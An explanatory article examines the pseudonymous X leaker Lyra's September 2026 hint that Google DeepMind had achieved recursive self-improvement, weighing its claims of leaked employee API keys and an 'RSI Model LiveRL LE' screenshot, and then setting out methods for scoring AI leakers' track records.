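# The AI leaker Lyra and its track record before the September 2026 post on recursive self-improvement

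## What Lyra posted in September 2026

Lyra is a pseudonymous account on the social network X that posts about AI companies' unreleased work. On the evening of 11 September 2026, it sent one line to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: "huge congRatulationS Indeed! @GoogleDeepMind". The line starts in lower case, and its only capitals outside the laboratory's handle spell RSI, the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next.

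Within two days of the post, Chinese news sites were asking whether Google DeepMind had achieved recursive self-improvement (RSI). The fullest account is *谷歌DeepMind，已经破解RSI?* ("Has Google DeepMind already cracked RSI?"), from 新智元 (Xin Zhi Yuan), a Chinese outlet that covers AI. To judge whether Lyra's hint reflected inside information, a reader needs to know who runs the account, what that person could see, how the account's earlier claims turned out, and what Google and reporters had already made public.

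A leaker is someone who publishes unreleased information about a company without its permission, or claims to. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, often one of many that a company makes during training and testing. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a company's models. The key determines which models the program can use, so an employee's key may give access to models that a customer's key does not.

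### Two meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean two very different things. In the weak sense, AI does part of the work of building the next model while people direct it. According to Xin Zhi Yuan, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol could help post-train a smaller model (post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a raw model into a usable one) and had saved its researchers weeks. This fits the weak sense because the researchers still directed the project.

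In the strong sense, the loop runs largely without people, and each round speeds up the next. In a hypothetical case, a model finds a flaw in the method that produced it, rewrites the training code, then trains and tests a successor. The successor takes over and finds the next flaw faster. A cycle that once took three months takes weeks, and then days. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that no company had reached this point as of August 2026. It reserved the phrase "full" RSI for AI that can repeatedly help build stronger successors with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

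Writers switch between the two senses, often without noticing. 钛媒体's *谷歌为何押注RSI？* ("Why is Google betting on RSI?"), an October article from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, defines the term as AI taking part in improving itself or in developing the next AI. OpenAI's July example meets that definition. So does the usage of Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. Faridi (2026), *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reported in November that he credited RSI for the laboratory's recent progress. Xin Zhi Yuan, by contrast, explains RSI as AI that rewrites its own training code and methods and shortens development cycles to days, which is the strong sense or close to it. A yes to "Has Google achieved RSI?" could therefore be unremarkable or startling, depending on which sense is meant.

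### The order of events

Xin Zhi Yuan reports that Lyra published the first post on the evening of 11 September, but doesn't give a time zone. If the outlet meant the time in Beijing or in California, where Google has its headquarters, Lyra posted between about 10:00 UTC on 11 September and 07:00 UTC on 12 September.

A few hours later a second account, Lentils, published a screenshot that appeared to show a reply from Google's API, which programs use to access the company's models. The reply listed a model with the code "rsi-model-liverl-le" and the display name "RSI Model LiveRL LE". Its input limit was 1,048,576 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and its output limit was 65,536. Lentils also avoided a direct claim, instead asking readers to imagine that Google DeepMind had such a model and ten dedicated training slots with similar names, numbered 00 to 09.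 Google has not explained "LiveRL". Users on X mostly took it to mean live reinforcement learning, in which a model continues to learn from feedback while it is in use. No third party had verified the screenshot, and Xin Zhi Yuan acknowledged that the name might be an internal test label or a prank.

Lyra then wrote publicly to Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, the company's site for developers. Lyra told him that Google didn't need to revoke all of Google DeepMind's API keys out of fear of Lyra, that Google's infrastructure had deeper security holes, and that Google could simply get in touch. Lyra added that the keys came from Google DeepMind employees and gave access to more than 1,000 internal checkpoints. Lentils followed with a taunt about smelling fear.

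Unlike the congratulation, these messages make claims that Google could confirm or deny, about keys, employees and a number of checkpoints. Google did neither. Xin Zhi Yuan reports as fact that Google withdrew a batch of keys that same night, but the only evidence it gives is Lyra's complaint.

Later, before the article came out, Lyra wrote that people should really read Google's official blog, and that anyone who looked at the gaps between the last few Flash releases would find the matter of RSI already very obvious. Google had released three versions of Flash, a line of models in its Gemini family, in six weeks. The latest came out on 2 September with a blog post that mentioned long-running loops of AI agents for evaluating and refining the models.

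This remark is the closest Lyra came in the sequence to saying outright that Google had RSI, but it weakens the impression the first post made. The capitals had looked like a signal from someone who had seen inside the company, whereas the later remark relies on a public blog and a release calendar. If those are enough to make RSI obvious, Lyra could have written the congratulation without an employee's API key. Someone with access might also point to public evidence, perhaps to draw attention away from that access, but the remark still gives an innocent explanation for the hint in Lyra's own words.

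Those words are translated, though, and could have lost a "might" or an "if". Xin Zhi Yuan prints the congratulation in its original English but gives the other messages in Chinese. It shows screenshots of the congratulation and the message to Kilpatrick, but quotes the remark about the blog without a screenshot or a time.

The other versions of the story are not independent sources. Sina, a Chinese portal, carried the same text as Xin Zhi Yuan, stamped 16:35 on 13 September. 中华网's *DeepMind跨过自我进化门槛了吗 RSI引发热议* (2026), published on the portal China.com less than six hours later, is a condensed version that follows Xin Zhi Yuan almost sentence by sentence. However, it replaces Xin Zhi Yuan's opening question, whether Google had got RSI working, with a statement that Google seems to have done so.

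### What the post asserts

Strictly speaking, it asserts nothing. A congratulation is neither true nor false. It does suggest something, because people congratulate each other on things already done, and with the capitals added the natural suggestion is that Google DeepMind has achieved RSI. That is what most readers took from it. But the line fits several states of the world:

1. A largely self-running loop exists inside Google DeepMind, with each model producing a better one. Xin Zhi Yuan's article ends close to this reading: if the screenshot is real, the first model in history that another model trained is already running in Google's machine rooms.
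2. Google DeepMind's models do some of the work on their successors, under human direction.
3. Google DeepMind has a model or a project with "RSI" in its name, whatever it may do. Lentils' screenshot, if genuine, supports this much and no more. Companies name projects after their ambitions all the time.
4. Lyra had read the September blog post and was congratulating the laboratory on it, or teasing it.

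Even proof that no self-running loop existed at Google DeepMind in September 2026 would not show that Lyra was wrong. The account could say it had meant the weaker kind of RSI, the name of a model, or the blog post, and nothing in the post would contradict it. The chance that at least one of these readings is true is at least as high as the chance that the most likely one is. The most likely reading, that Google was using AI to help improve its AI, was close to public knowledge nine days before the post. The hint was therefore almost certain to be right in some sense, so the account earns very little credit if it is.

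The post also gives no date, which makes it even harder to disprove. If Google announces a self-running loop in 2028, people could cite the post as an early sign, but if Google never announces one, no deadline will have passed. An invented example of a claim that could fail is "Google DeepMind has trained a model without researchers choosing the experiments, and will release it by 1 October." A missed release date would count against that claim, as would an account from Google of how its researchers had chosen the experiments.

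Xin Zhi Yuan tried to supply the missing test. It argued that if a Gemini 3.9 Flash appeared on schedule three weeks later, Google's sentence about recursive refinement would no longer be mere rhetoric. Lyra had made no such prediction, and the test is a poor one because more staff, more chips or smaller changes per version would also speed up releases. Elsewhere in the article, the outlet gives up on testing and writes that Google had already made public the fact the screenshot points to, whether the screenshot is real or fake. By that reasoning, even proof of forgery would not count against the story.

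A hint could be genuine, because someone with real access has good reasons to write in code. An open statement may expose a source or invite legal action, while a dated riddle lets its author claim credit later. But someone with no access has equally good reasons, because a riddle that turns out to be empty does its author no harm. The capitals are about what one would expect from either person.

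### The first reactions

The post quickly drew more than a thousand likes. According to Xin Zhi Yuan, half the commenters wanted to know what inside information the account had, and the other half were trying to find out who was behind it. The even split is surely a figure of speech, but commenters who were asking who ran the account were not relying on its past accuracy. They were responding to the mystery of the account's identity and to the subject of the post. The number of likes is also a better measure of attention than of belief.

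Timing also helped the story spread. The outlet credits another account, ChrisGPT, with making it take off by attaching a Business Insider report about Google co-founder Sergey Brin's push for RSI. Readers therefore saw the hint alongside press coverage that made it plausible.

The most instructive reaction came from Chubby, an X user who had been speculating about the rumour and then found what looked like confirmation from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Amodei published an essay on Saturday 12 September calling for slower development of AI. The essay was out by 18:04 UTC that day, when *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) presented it in full to French readers. That time was at least eleven hours after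 Lyra's post, on either reading of "evening".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Amodei called this recursive self-improvement (RSI) and wrote that "it is starting to happen across the industry", including at Anthropic. Chubby concluded that the rumour was true and that RSI had been achieved.

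Amodei's passage is at most weak evidence for Lyra's claim. It says "starting to happen", which falls short of "achieved", and it names Anthropic and links to an OpenAI page but does not mention Google. An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. Amodei's sentence is a general statement about the industry in a long essay with a three-step policy plan, and he would very probably have written it even if Lyra had never posted and Google DeepMind had no unusual system. He also does not seem to have thought that anyone had achieved full recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his follow-up essay, in which he offers a short waiting period at Anthropic as a first step towards a speed limit "to prevent full RSI". That would be an odd aim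 if he believed a competitor had already achieved it.

Chubby's reasoning holds for the weak sense of recursive self-improvement. If AI is helping to build AI across the industry, Google DeepMind is probably doing it too. But in that sense, what Lyra wrote in capitals was already known.

People made the same leap again that month. On 30 September, the day Google released Gemini 4 Argon, the Google DeepMind researcher Zirui Wang posted half-jokingly that the model had officially surpassed him and that he had nothing left to teach it. TMTPost reported that the joke soon led people to speculate more boldly that Google might have achieved RSI.

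## Who is behind the account and what access it claimed

Nobody has publicly established who runs Lyra. The account's full handle is @lyraxana, according to Андрусяк (2026), in *Штучний інтелект Google міг створити розумнішу версію самого себе* ("Google's AI may have created a smarter version of itself"), published on the Ukrainian news site Focus on 12 September, the day after the congratulation. Andrusiak, as the name is spelled in Latin letters, calls Lyra an authoritative insider but names no earlier scoop, employer or colleague to support the description. Technology writers often use "insider" for anyone who regularly publishes leaks, so the word may not mean that Lyra works at Google. Xin Zhi Yuan just calls Lyra a leak account.

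Neither article gives Lyra's name, job, country or profile text. Both also omit the account's age, although X shows the month of joining on every profile. The age matters because someone with an old account and many followers has more to lose from a false claim than someone with a new account, who can start again under another name. Both articles use a masculine pronoun for Lyra without giving any basis for it. In Ukrainian, the pronoun follows the grammatical gender of the noun for "insider".

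Lyra's connection to Lentils is just as unclear. The accounts posted about the same subject on the same night, and Lentils backed Lyra up with the taunt about fear. They could belong to one person, two friends, or two strangers, one of whom joined in after seeing the other's post. If two people had separately seen an RSI model in Google's systems, their accounts would be much better evidence than one person's. But if Lentils got the screenshot from Lyra, or both relied on the same employee, there is only one source.

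### The keys and the checkpoints

All public information about Lyra's access comes from Lyra. The claims about employees' keys and 1,000 checkpoints appear in Xin Zhi Yuan but not in Andrusiak, who reports only the complaint that Google had revoked keys. The checkpoint count therefore rests on the word of one pseudonymous account, as translated by one outlet. The number isn't implausible, since laboratories save checkpoints throughout training and a single run can leave dozens. It would also be easy to make up, and nobody outside Google can check it.

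The two translations also differ on Lyra's warning. The Chinese version refers to deeper security holes, while the Ukrainian one refers only to deeper "problems". If the English original didn't mention security, Lyra's claim was vaguer than the one Chinese readers saw.

The sources disagree more about how many keys Google revoked. In both translations, Lyra complained that Google had revoked all of Google DeepMind's API keys. Andrusiak writes that Google had allegedly revoked Lyra's own, and Xin Zhi Yuan reports that it revoked a batch of related keys. Revoking one leaked key is routine, but revoking every key at the laboratory would have interrupted many researchers on a Friday afternoon in California, and at least one of them would probably have said so publicly.

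It is also hard to see how Lyra could have known that all the keys were gone. Someone whose key stops working can't tell from that how many others have failed, or why. Keys also lapse for routine reasons, such as scheduled replacement, so "out of fear of me" is at best a guess about Google's motives.

The timing raises another doubt. X post IDs record when each post went up, and Andrusiak links to both of Lyra's posts. The IDs date the congratulation to 19:21 UTC on 11 September and the complaint to 20:40, 79 minutes later. Xin Zhi Yuan places Lentils' screenshot a few hours after the congratulation but before the complaint, which is impossible with a gap that short. If the screenshot did come hours later, Lyra had already complained about revoked keys by then, so Google can't have revoked them in response to it. The revocation, even if it happened, would then not help confirm the screenshot.

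Xin Zhi Yuan also wrote that Google and Google DeepMind had not said a word. Google had issued no statement, but Andrusiak reports that Kilpatrick commented under Lyra's complaint that he had no idea which API keys Lyra meant.

Kilpatrick said he didn't know what Lyra was talking about, which counts slightly against Lyra's story. He works on the products that developers reach with such keys, so he would probably have heard if Google had cancelled every key at Google DeepMind. He would be much less likely to have heard if it had cancelled only one. A security team could have acted without telling him, or he could have preferred not to discuss it in public. He also didn't deny that an outsider had gained access.

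Public reporting up to early December 2026 seems to include no further comment from Google or Kilpatrick about the keys and nothing new about who runs the account. Faridi reported that Kavukcuoglu credited RSI in November for the laboratory's better results and faster releases. That remark was about how Google builds models, so it doesn't show whether Lyra ever held a key.

### An employee, a borrowed key or no access

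Lyra could be a Google DeepMind employee, an outsider using an employee's key, or an outsider with no access at all.

An employee on the right team could know the most, including what a model was for, how its training had gone and whether colleagues thought the result was important. But Google DeepMind is large, and an employee on another team might know little more than the project's name and some gossip. Lyra's messages also read like an outsider's, since they describe the keys as coming from employees, speak of "your" infrastructure and invite Google to get in touch. An employee might write that way as a disguise.

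The best public evidence that an employee is behind the account would be a specific detail that outsiders couldn't have guessed and that Google later confirmed. On 1 September, for example, Pearl (2026), in *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping*, described a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous insiders, that Google could release Gemini 3.8 Flash, also known as "Skimaki", as early as the next day. Google released it the next day. Those insiders were anonymous to readers, but a newspaper normally knows who its sources are and can ask how they know. No reporter has publicly vouched for Lyra in this way.

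Lyra claims to be an outsider with an employee's key. Lyra could have obtained the key without the employee's deliberate help. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a site that investigates computer crime, reported that a key belonging to a member of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had leaked. The key gave access to private language models that appeared to have been custom-made for working with internal data from Musk's companies. The xAI case shows that this kind of exposure happens at AI companies, which makes Lyra's story possible but doesn't confirm it.

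Such a person could see the names of unreleased models and perhaps try some of them, but would not automatically see the research behind them. Confirmation from Google of a security incident would be strong evidence for this explanation, as would a series of unreleased model names, posted with dates, that later turned out to be real.

By 11 September, an outsider with no access could have read Google's September blog post and the report on Brin's push for RSI. The codename "Skimaki" had also reached the press, so anyone could repeat it and sound well connected. Writing the congratulation required only this public information. The claims about keys and checkpoints, if true, would have required knowledge or access beyond it.

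Inventing such material is not rare. A commenter on *continual learning achieved*, a post on the forum LessWrong about another supposed breakthrough, described a different X account as "notorious on X for making things up" and was dismayed that the post had 47 upvotes anyway. This shows that an invented breakthrough can find an audience even among readers who follow AI closely, which gives people a reason to invent one, but it has no bearing on Lyra's honesty.

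Lyra might have repeated a model name, real or fake, that came from somebody else, believing it but having no way to check it. An earlier post elsewhere with the same material would be public evidence of this. Evidence that Lyra invented the material would be an admission, or proof that someone had edited an image. People who make things up rarely supply either, so invention is the hardest explanation to prove even when it is correct.

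Of the three explanations, the employee seems least likely, because Lyra's own messages suggest otherwise and no other evidence supports it. Choosing between the other two is much harder. A borrowed key fits the messages best, but someone without a key could also have written them. Having no access fits Kilpatrick's puzzlement and doesn't require anything unusual to have happened at Google. Lyra may also have had one working key and exaggerated the rest.

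### Testing the screenshot

Lentils' screenshot, which shows an entry for "rsi-model-liverl-le", is the only thing resembling a document in the affair. The ten numbered "training slots" come from Lentils' accompanying text. Their names differ slightly, ending in "ns" and a number instead of "le", and nobody has explained either ending.

The entry's exact-looking token limits, 1,048,576 and 65,536, are 1,024 × 1,024 and 64 × 1,024, which engineers round to 1M and 64K. Runware's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite*, a sales page for a publicly available model, lists the same limits, with 1M tokens of context and 64K of output. Xin Zhi Yuan noted that the limits exactly matched the existing Gemini range and gave this as a reason not to rule out a prank.

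The layout is also public. Coda's *Basic Usage*, a help page for a tool that fetches information about Gemini models, shows a record for the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. The record has fields for the model's name, display name, version, description and token limits. Anyone who had seen such a record could type a new one with a different name.

A real internal model would very likely have the usual limits and a forger would very likely copy them, so the match rules out a careless fake but is otherwise weak evidence that the screenshot is real. If, to use invented figures, 90% of real entries and 80% of forgeries had these limits, because a few forgers are careless, a reader who started at 50% confidence that the screenshot was real would move to about 53%.

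The name "Skimaki" gives no hint of what the model is, but "RSI Model LiveRL LE" refers openly to recursive self-improvement, the most sensitive thing Google could be working on. That seems an odd name for a secret breakthrough. A forger who had just read Lyra's riddle and wanted to supply the answer would naturally choose it. But engineers often give internal test models plain descriptive labels because only colleagues are supposed to see them, so the name could be real and the model quite ordinary.

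Later releases don't settle the matter either. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, lists the Gemini 4 models as Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon, none of which resembles the name in the screenshot. But "Gemini 3.8 Flash" doesn't resemble that model's internal name, "Skimaki", so a public name can differ completely from the internal one. Better evidence would be the same entry from a second person shown to have separate access, or an acknowledgement from Google.

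### What a model name can show

Even if the screenshot is real and Lyra did have a list of 1,000 checkpoints, it would still be unclear what Google had achieved. "RSI" in a model's name could mean that another model had trained it, that its job was to help improve other models, that it belonged to a team with RSI in its title, or that researchers had used it to test an idea that didn't work. Failed experiments leave checkpoints too. The record on the Coda page has a description field, but Xin Zhi Yuan reports no description for the RSI entry.

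The "LiveRL" part is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. If it stands for live reinforcement learning, it describes a kind of self-improvement, but not necessarily a recursive one. A customer-service model could learn from thousands of conversations to handle refunds much better without getting better at designing AI systems. People could also have designed the whole learning procedure and be supervising it closely. "Live" might mean something else, since several AI benchmarks use the word in their names because their developers keep adding new questions.

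Someone with a working key might be able to question the model directly. This could show that it was unusually capable, which would be news, but not how it was made, since either a self-running loop or several hundred people with a great many chips could produce a very good model. Asking the model how it was trained wouldn't be reliable, because language models often give false accounts of their own training.

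Knowing whether Google had RSI in the strong sense would require records from several rounds of development, showing which experiments the system chose for itself, how often researchers stepped in, and whether each round made the next one faster. Researchers on the project would have such records, but someone with a borrowed key probably would not. So if Lyra's story about the keys is true, Lyra could have seen a model with RSI in its name and still have had to guess whether Google had achieved it. Lyra's later advice to read Google's blog would be consistent with this.

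## Lyra's earlier claims about AI labs and how they turned out

A limited search of news coverage found no dated claim by Lyra about any AI company from before 11 September 2026. Earlier claims may well exist, because the search did not cover the account's own posts on X, where they would be easiest to find. Lyra's track record can't be judged until someone lists those claims and how they turned out.

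A documented record would give the date and wording of each claim, whether the information was already public, and what the company later announced. Each claim would then get a verdict of right, partly right, wrong or not checkable. A claim that names a model correctly but misses its release date by a month would be partly right. A claim that only repeats published news would be right, but the account would get no credit for it.

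Lyra's September posts would add little to such a list, since they were either uncheckable or based on public information.

### Lyra's reputation before the post

Nobody covering the September post seems to have pointed to an earlier success, not even Andrusiak, who called Lyra authoritative.

Two phrases in the article hint that Lyra had a track record. In Andrusiak's translation, Lyra told Google not to be "so afraid" of the account, which would make most sense if Google already knew it as a nuisance. Andrusiak also wrote that Google had allegedly revoked Lyra's keys because of "these leaks", but the only post the article had described by then was the congratulation, which contained no leak. Andrusiak may have had earlier leaks in mind, but the plural is at least as likely to be loose wording, and Lyra may have been boasting in its remark to Google.

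The thousand-odd likes suggest that Lyra already had followers, or that people with followers shared the post, as ChrisGPT did. Lyra's followers could have come for accurate leaks, jokes or gossip. Kilpatrick's reply isn't evidence of a good reputation either, since Lyra had tagged him in a public complaint about his company's security.

On 2 September, Chubby, the X user who later took Amodei's essay as confirmation of the rumour, named Dan, Leo, Chris, Chetaslua and M1Astra as accurate leakers. The list may have continued after those five names, so it doesn't show that Chubby left Lyra out, and even a complete list would be one enthusiast's opinion.

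### The summer's leaks about Google

Many details about Google's plans leaked that summer, and the press credited them to people other than Lyra. In early July, 卜 collected rumours about Gemini 3.5 Pro, a large model Google had first promised for June, in *谷歌要放大招?* ("Is Google about to make its big move?") for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The rumours gave a release date of 17 July. Developers on X were also sharing their impressions of a leaked version, which was supposedly very good at designing web pages and drawing pictures in code. One of the sample pictures closely resembled Kilpatrick.

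According to other rumours, Google DeepMind had abandoned the base of an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and repeated pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company was also rumoured to be working on a model called Gemini 4 Flash.

Bu (the author's surname in Latin letters) credits the report of the retraining and the new date to the technology site Geeky Gadgets, which cited a source called Universe of AI on the purpose of the retraining. The picture of Kilpatrick came from a developer posting as QASIM-livelifewithai. The article doesn't mention Lyra, but it attributes one fairly specific claim, that the model still couldn't beat its main rivals from Anthropic and OpenAI at the hardest long tasks, to an unnamed leaker. That leaker could have been almost anyone, so the article doesn't rule out a role for Lyra in the July leaks.

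The 17 July date was probably wrong. On 14 August, a Wallstreetcn headline still listed the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro among the problems facing Google's new head of AI. In September, Xin Zhi Yuan wrote that Google's new flagship had been delayed by two months because its coding wasn't good enough. Neither article reports that Lyra repeated the July date, which would count as a miss, or publicly predicted the delay, which would count in its favour.

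The same is true of the "Skimaki" leak, which Pearl credited to the Wall Street Journal. Lyra may have posted the name earlier, but only a dated post would show that.

### The kinds of claim Lyra has been tested on

There is therefore no documented test of Lyra's claims of any kind, whether about model names, release dates, sample outputs, events inside a company or research results. Some of these are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can check a predicted release date once it has passed, and a launch announcement sometimes shows whether a leaked name was right. Once a model is out, users can compare its output with the leaked samples, though the company may have changed the model in the meantime.

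Claims about events inside a company are harder to check. Google could retrain a model from scratch without announcing it, and a late release wouldn't confirm the retraining, because a chip shortage or a failed safety test could also cause a delay. Claims about research results can be even harder to check, especially when the result is as loosely defined as recursive self-improvement.

The July rumour about retraining is the closest of these to a claim about RSI, because it concerns how Google made a model as well as when it would appear. A specific claim of that sort by Lyra, later confirmed by Google, would be the most relevant entry in the account's record, because it would suggest that Lyra could learn how a model was developed. No such claim is documented, nor is any earlier claim by Lyra about RSI.

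### What the missing record suggests

Neither Xin Zhi Yuan's article nor Andrusiak's says that Lyra had correctly revealed an earlier model, which makes a famous earlier scoop somewhat less likely. Xin Zhi Yuan argues that the rumour fits the facts, and a line about such a success would have helped that argument. Andrusiak could have used the same line to justify the word "authoritative".

Neither article mentions earlier mistakes, but this is weaker evidence and doesn't show that Lyra had a clean record. Failed predictions would have undermined the story, and neither article shows any sign that its author looked for them. Both outlets could also have missed small successes, especially if Lyra had few readers at the time.

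The account's timeline could fill much of this gap. Readers can use the post ID of an earlier claim to check whether it came before the company's announcement. But an account has most reason to delete its wrong predictions, so a list based only on the remaining posts could make Lyra look more accurate than it was.

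## How to judge a leaker's record, with other accounts as comparison

A leaker's record is a list of separate claims. To score one, a reader can take it through four steps, in this order:

1. Fix the wording and the date. Copy the post exactly, with its time, before looking up what happened. People who know the outcome tend to read it back into a vague claim.
2. Find out whether the claim was already public. If it was, the leaker gets no credit for being right, though an error still counts as an error.
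3. Count the misses, including deleted ones. Archived pages, screenshots and other users' replies sometimes preserve a deleted post.
4. Compare the past successes with the new claim. Someone who keeps getting model names right has shown knowledge of model names.

A claim is easy to judge when it names a test, a number and a deadline. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, quotes a pseudonymous account, @chatgpt21, that predicted a score of "75% on humanity's last exam" by the end of the year. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests AI models on very hard questions, was 37.2%, so the review marked the prediction false.

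A grader can sometimes check the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the result. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, recalls reviewing futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding that both the results and the reasoning were generally wrong. This is rarely possible with leakers, because a leak depends on a source that the leaker usually hides. A grader therefore has to judge leakers almost entirely by their results.

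### Leo's two dates

Leo, who posts on X as @synthwavedd, is a good test case because the account has a strong reputation. On 19 August 2026, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* called Leo "a reliable AI leaker" with more than 34,000 followers. The article said that Chubby, which has more than 130,000 followers, picks up Leo's posts, and that writers and investors then add their own speculation.

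On 6 August, Leo said that OpenAI would release a model called Astra in the week of 10 August. The name was right, but Leo deserves no credit for it because it was already public. Five days earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had attributed its results to an internal version of "Astra, our next major model". Gizmodo reported the announcement and also mentioned an anonymously sourced story about Astra in The Information, a technology news site.

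Leo added the date himself, and it was wrong. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September, eighteen days after the end of the week Leo had given. According to the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, only a limited set of organisations got the model that day, and paying ChatGPT users and developers had to wait a little longer. The delay doesn't affect Leo's score, but a grader has to decide in advance what counts as a "release", because a limited launch could fall inside the predicted week and the wider one outside it.

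Leo had also reported in June that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was due on 30 June, but Google still hadn't released it in late August. Much of this claim was already public too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said on 19 May that the model would arrive in June, so Leo added only the day.

The day wasn't hard to guess either. On 18 June the forecasting company FutureSearch put the most likely release date at 1 July, one day after Leo's date. It took Pichai's promise and added a few weeks for Google's usual delay (*Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date*, 2026). Since an outsider could get almost the same answer from a public speech, Leo's date would have been weak evidence of access even if it had been right. Google may still have been planning to launch on 30 June, and Leo may have heard so from someone who knew.

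### When a company changes its plan

Leo has a decent excuse for the Astra date. On Friday 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. In OpenAI's safety rules, the "critical" level covers models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. A White House official then told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "their plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

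"Last night" was 6 August, the day of Leo's post, so Leo could have shared a real launch date only hours before OpenAI abandoned it.

There is a good case for not counting that as a miss, because a leaker doesn't control the company. If the question is whether someone has inside access, an accurate report of a plan is enough to show it, whatever the company does next. Plans also changed a lot that summer. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in June while US officials reviewed its security risks. Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because it was weak at coding, and FutureSearch cites a Bloomberg report that new training data in late June made the results worse.

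Outsiders can't see a company's launch plans, so anyone who invents a date can say afterwards that the company moved it. Launches slip so often that this excuse will usually sound plausible, but a grader who always accepts it will never record a miss.

FutureSearch gave an 80% chance that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out between 23 June and 6 August. When that period ended without a release, it called the forecast wrong and refused to give itself partial credit. That standard is right for a forecaster, who is supposed to allow for delays, and for a leaker who writes that a company "will release" a model. It is too harsh for a leaker who writes that a company "plans to" release one, which is another reason to copy the leaker's exact words.

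The fairest approach is to give each of Leo's dates two scores, one as a prediction and one as a report of the company's plans. Both dates were wrong as predictions. To count as accurate reports of plans, they need support from someone other than Leo. The White House official's remark slightly supports the Astra report, since a company can only delay a release it had been planning, but it doesn't show which week OpenAI had in mind. Pichai's promise supports June for Gemini but not the 30th. Both reports are therefore unconfirmed and shouldn't count as successes.

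The Astra excuse is also open to question, because someone close to the launch might well have known that the date was uncertain. A careful leaker would have passed on that uncertainty along with the date. Axios reported that earlier in the same week, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff had described slowing down testing while they improved security. OpenAI's worrying test results had also been coming in over several days.

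### A teaser and some deleted posts

The Strawberry Man account, another pseudonymous source of AI rumours, posted a teaser on Wednesday 10 June 2026 about a launch the next day. If the teaser referred to an OpenAI model, it was wrong. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no new model in ChatGPT between 28 May and 9 July, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026) dates the introduction of GPT-5.6 to 26 June, fifteen days after the predicted launch.

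The vaguer message, that OpenAI had something coming, was already in the news. Digital Today, a South Korean technology site, relayed a 10 June report by The Information that OpenAI would release a new model that month. As with Leo, the account could claim only the day as its own.

Strawberry Man could also say that OpenAI changed its plans, since it did postpone GPT-5.6 that June. But there is no sign that the original date was 11 June, so the teaser has even less support than Leo's Astra report. GPT-5.6 happened to reach ChatGPT on a Thursday, exactly four weeks after 11 June, so someone who remembered only "Thursday" might count the teaser as a success.

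Deleted posts cause a different problem, as an older dispute shows. In September 2023, an X account called Jimmy Apples started a rumour that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) internally. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Jorterder (2023) concluded in the LessWrong post *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* that the account belonged to a credible insider.

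A commenter with the username Person disagreed. Person wrote that some of Jimmy Apples' past predictions were easy to explain by "a common trick used by sports fans on twitter", presumably posting every possible result before a match and deleting the wrong ones afterwards. The evidence for the others was shaky because Jimmy Apples deleted his posts every few months, leaving only other people's copies. Person also would not accept a claim that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022 with 125 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

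Person didn't show that the deleted posts were the predictions that turned out wrong. People who leak company secrets have other reasons to clear their accounts, such as fear of being identified. Whatever the motive, nobody can work out what share of an account's predictions came true once many of them are gone, so a reader can discount such a record without accusing anyone of cheating.

In a companion post, *Investigating the rumors of OpenAI achieving AGI*, Jorterder argued more modestly that the rumour was worth investigating if it came from someone who had made correct predictions before. That seems right, but a rumour can be worth investigating and still probably be false.

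Jimmy Apples' claim that OpenAI had built AGI now looks wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed it at the time, according to Person. When similar rumours spread in January 2025, Altman replied that OpenAI had not built AGI (Fortune, 2025). Companies can have reasons to deny such claims, so the denials don't settle the matter alone. But in September 2026, almost three years after Jimmy Apples' post, reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, and he answered, "I think it might be about this model" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

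### Luck, deletion and small samples

Suppose someone with no inside information makes ten predictions, each with a 50% chance of being right. On average, five come true. If that person then deletes the wrong ones, a visitor to the profile sees about five predictions, all correct.

Admirers can produce the same effect by sharing only the successes. Someone guessing ten coin flips has about a 95% chance of getting at least three right, and admirers could share just those.

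A leaker can build a perfect record by luck, even without hiding any wrong predictions. If a hundred people each predict three coin flips, on average twelve or thirteen will get all three right. Leakers who get lucky this way gain followers and appear on lists of accurate leakers, and they may believe they have a talent for prediction.

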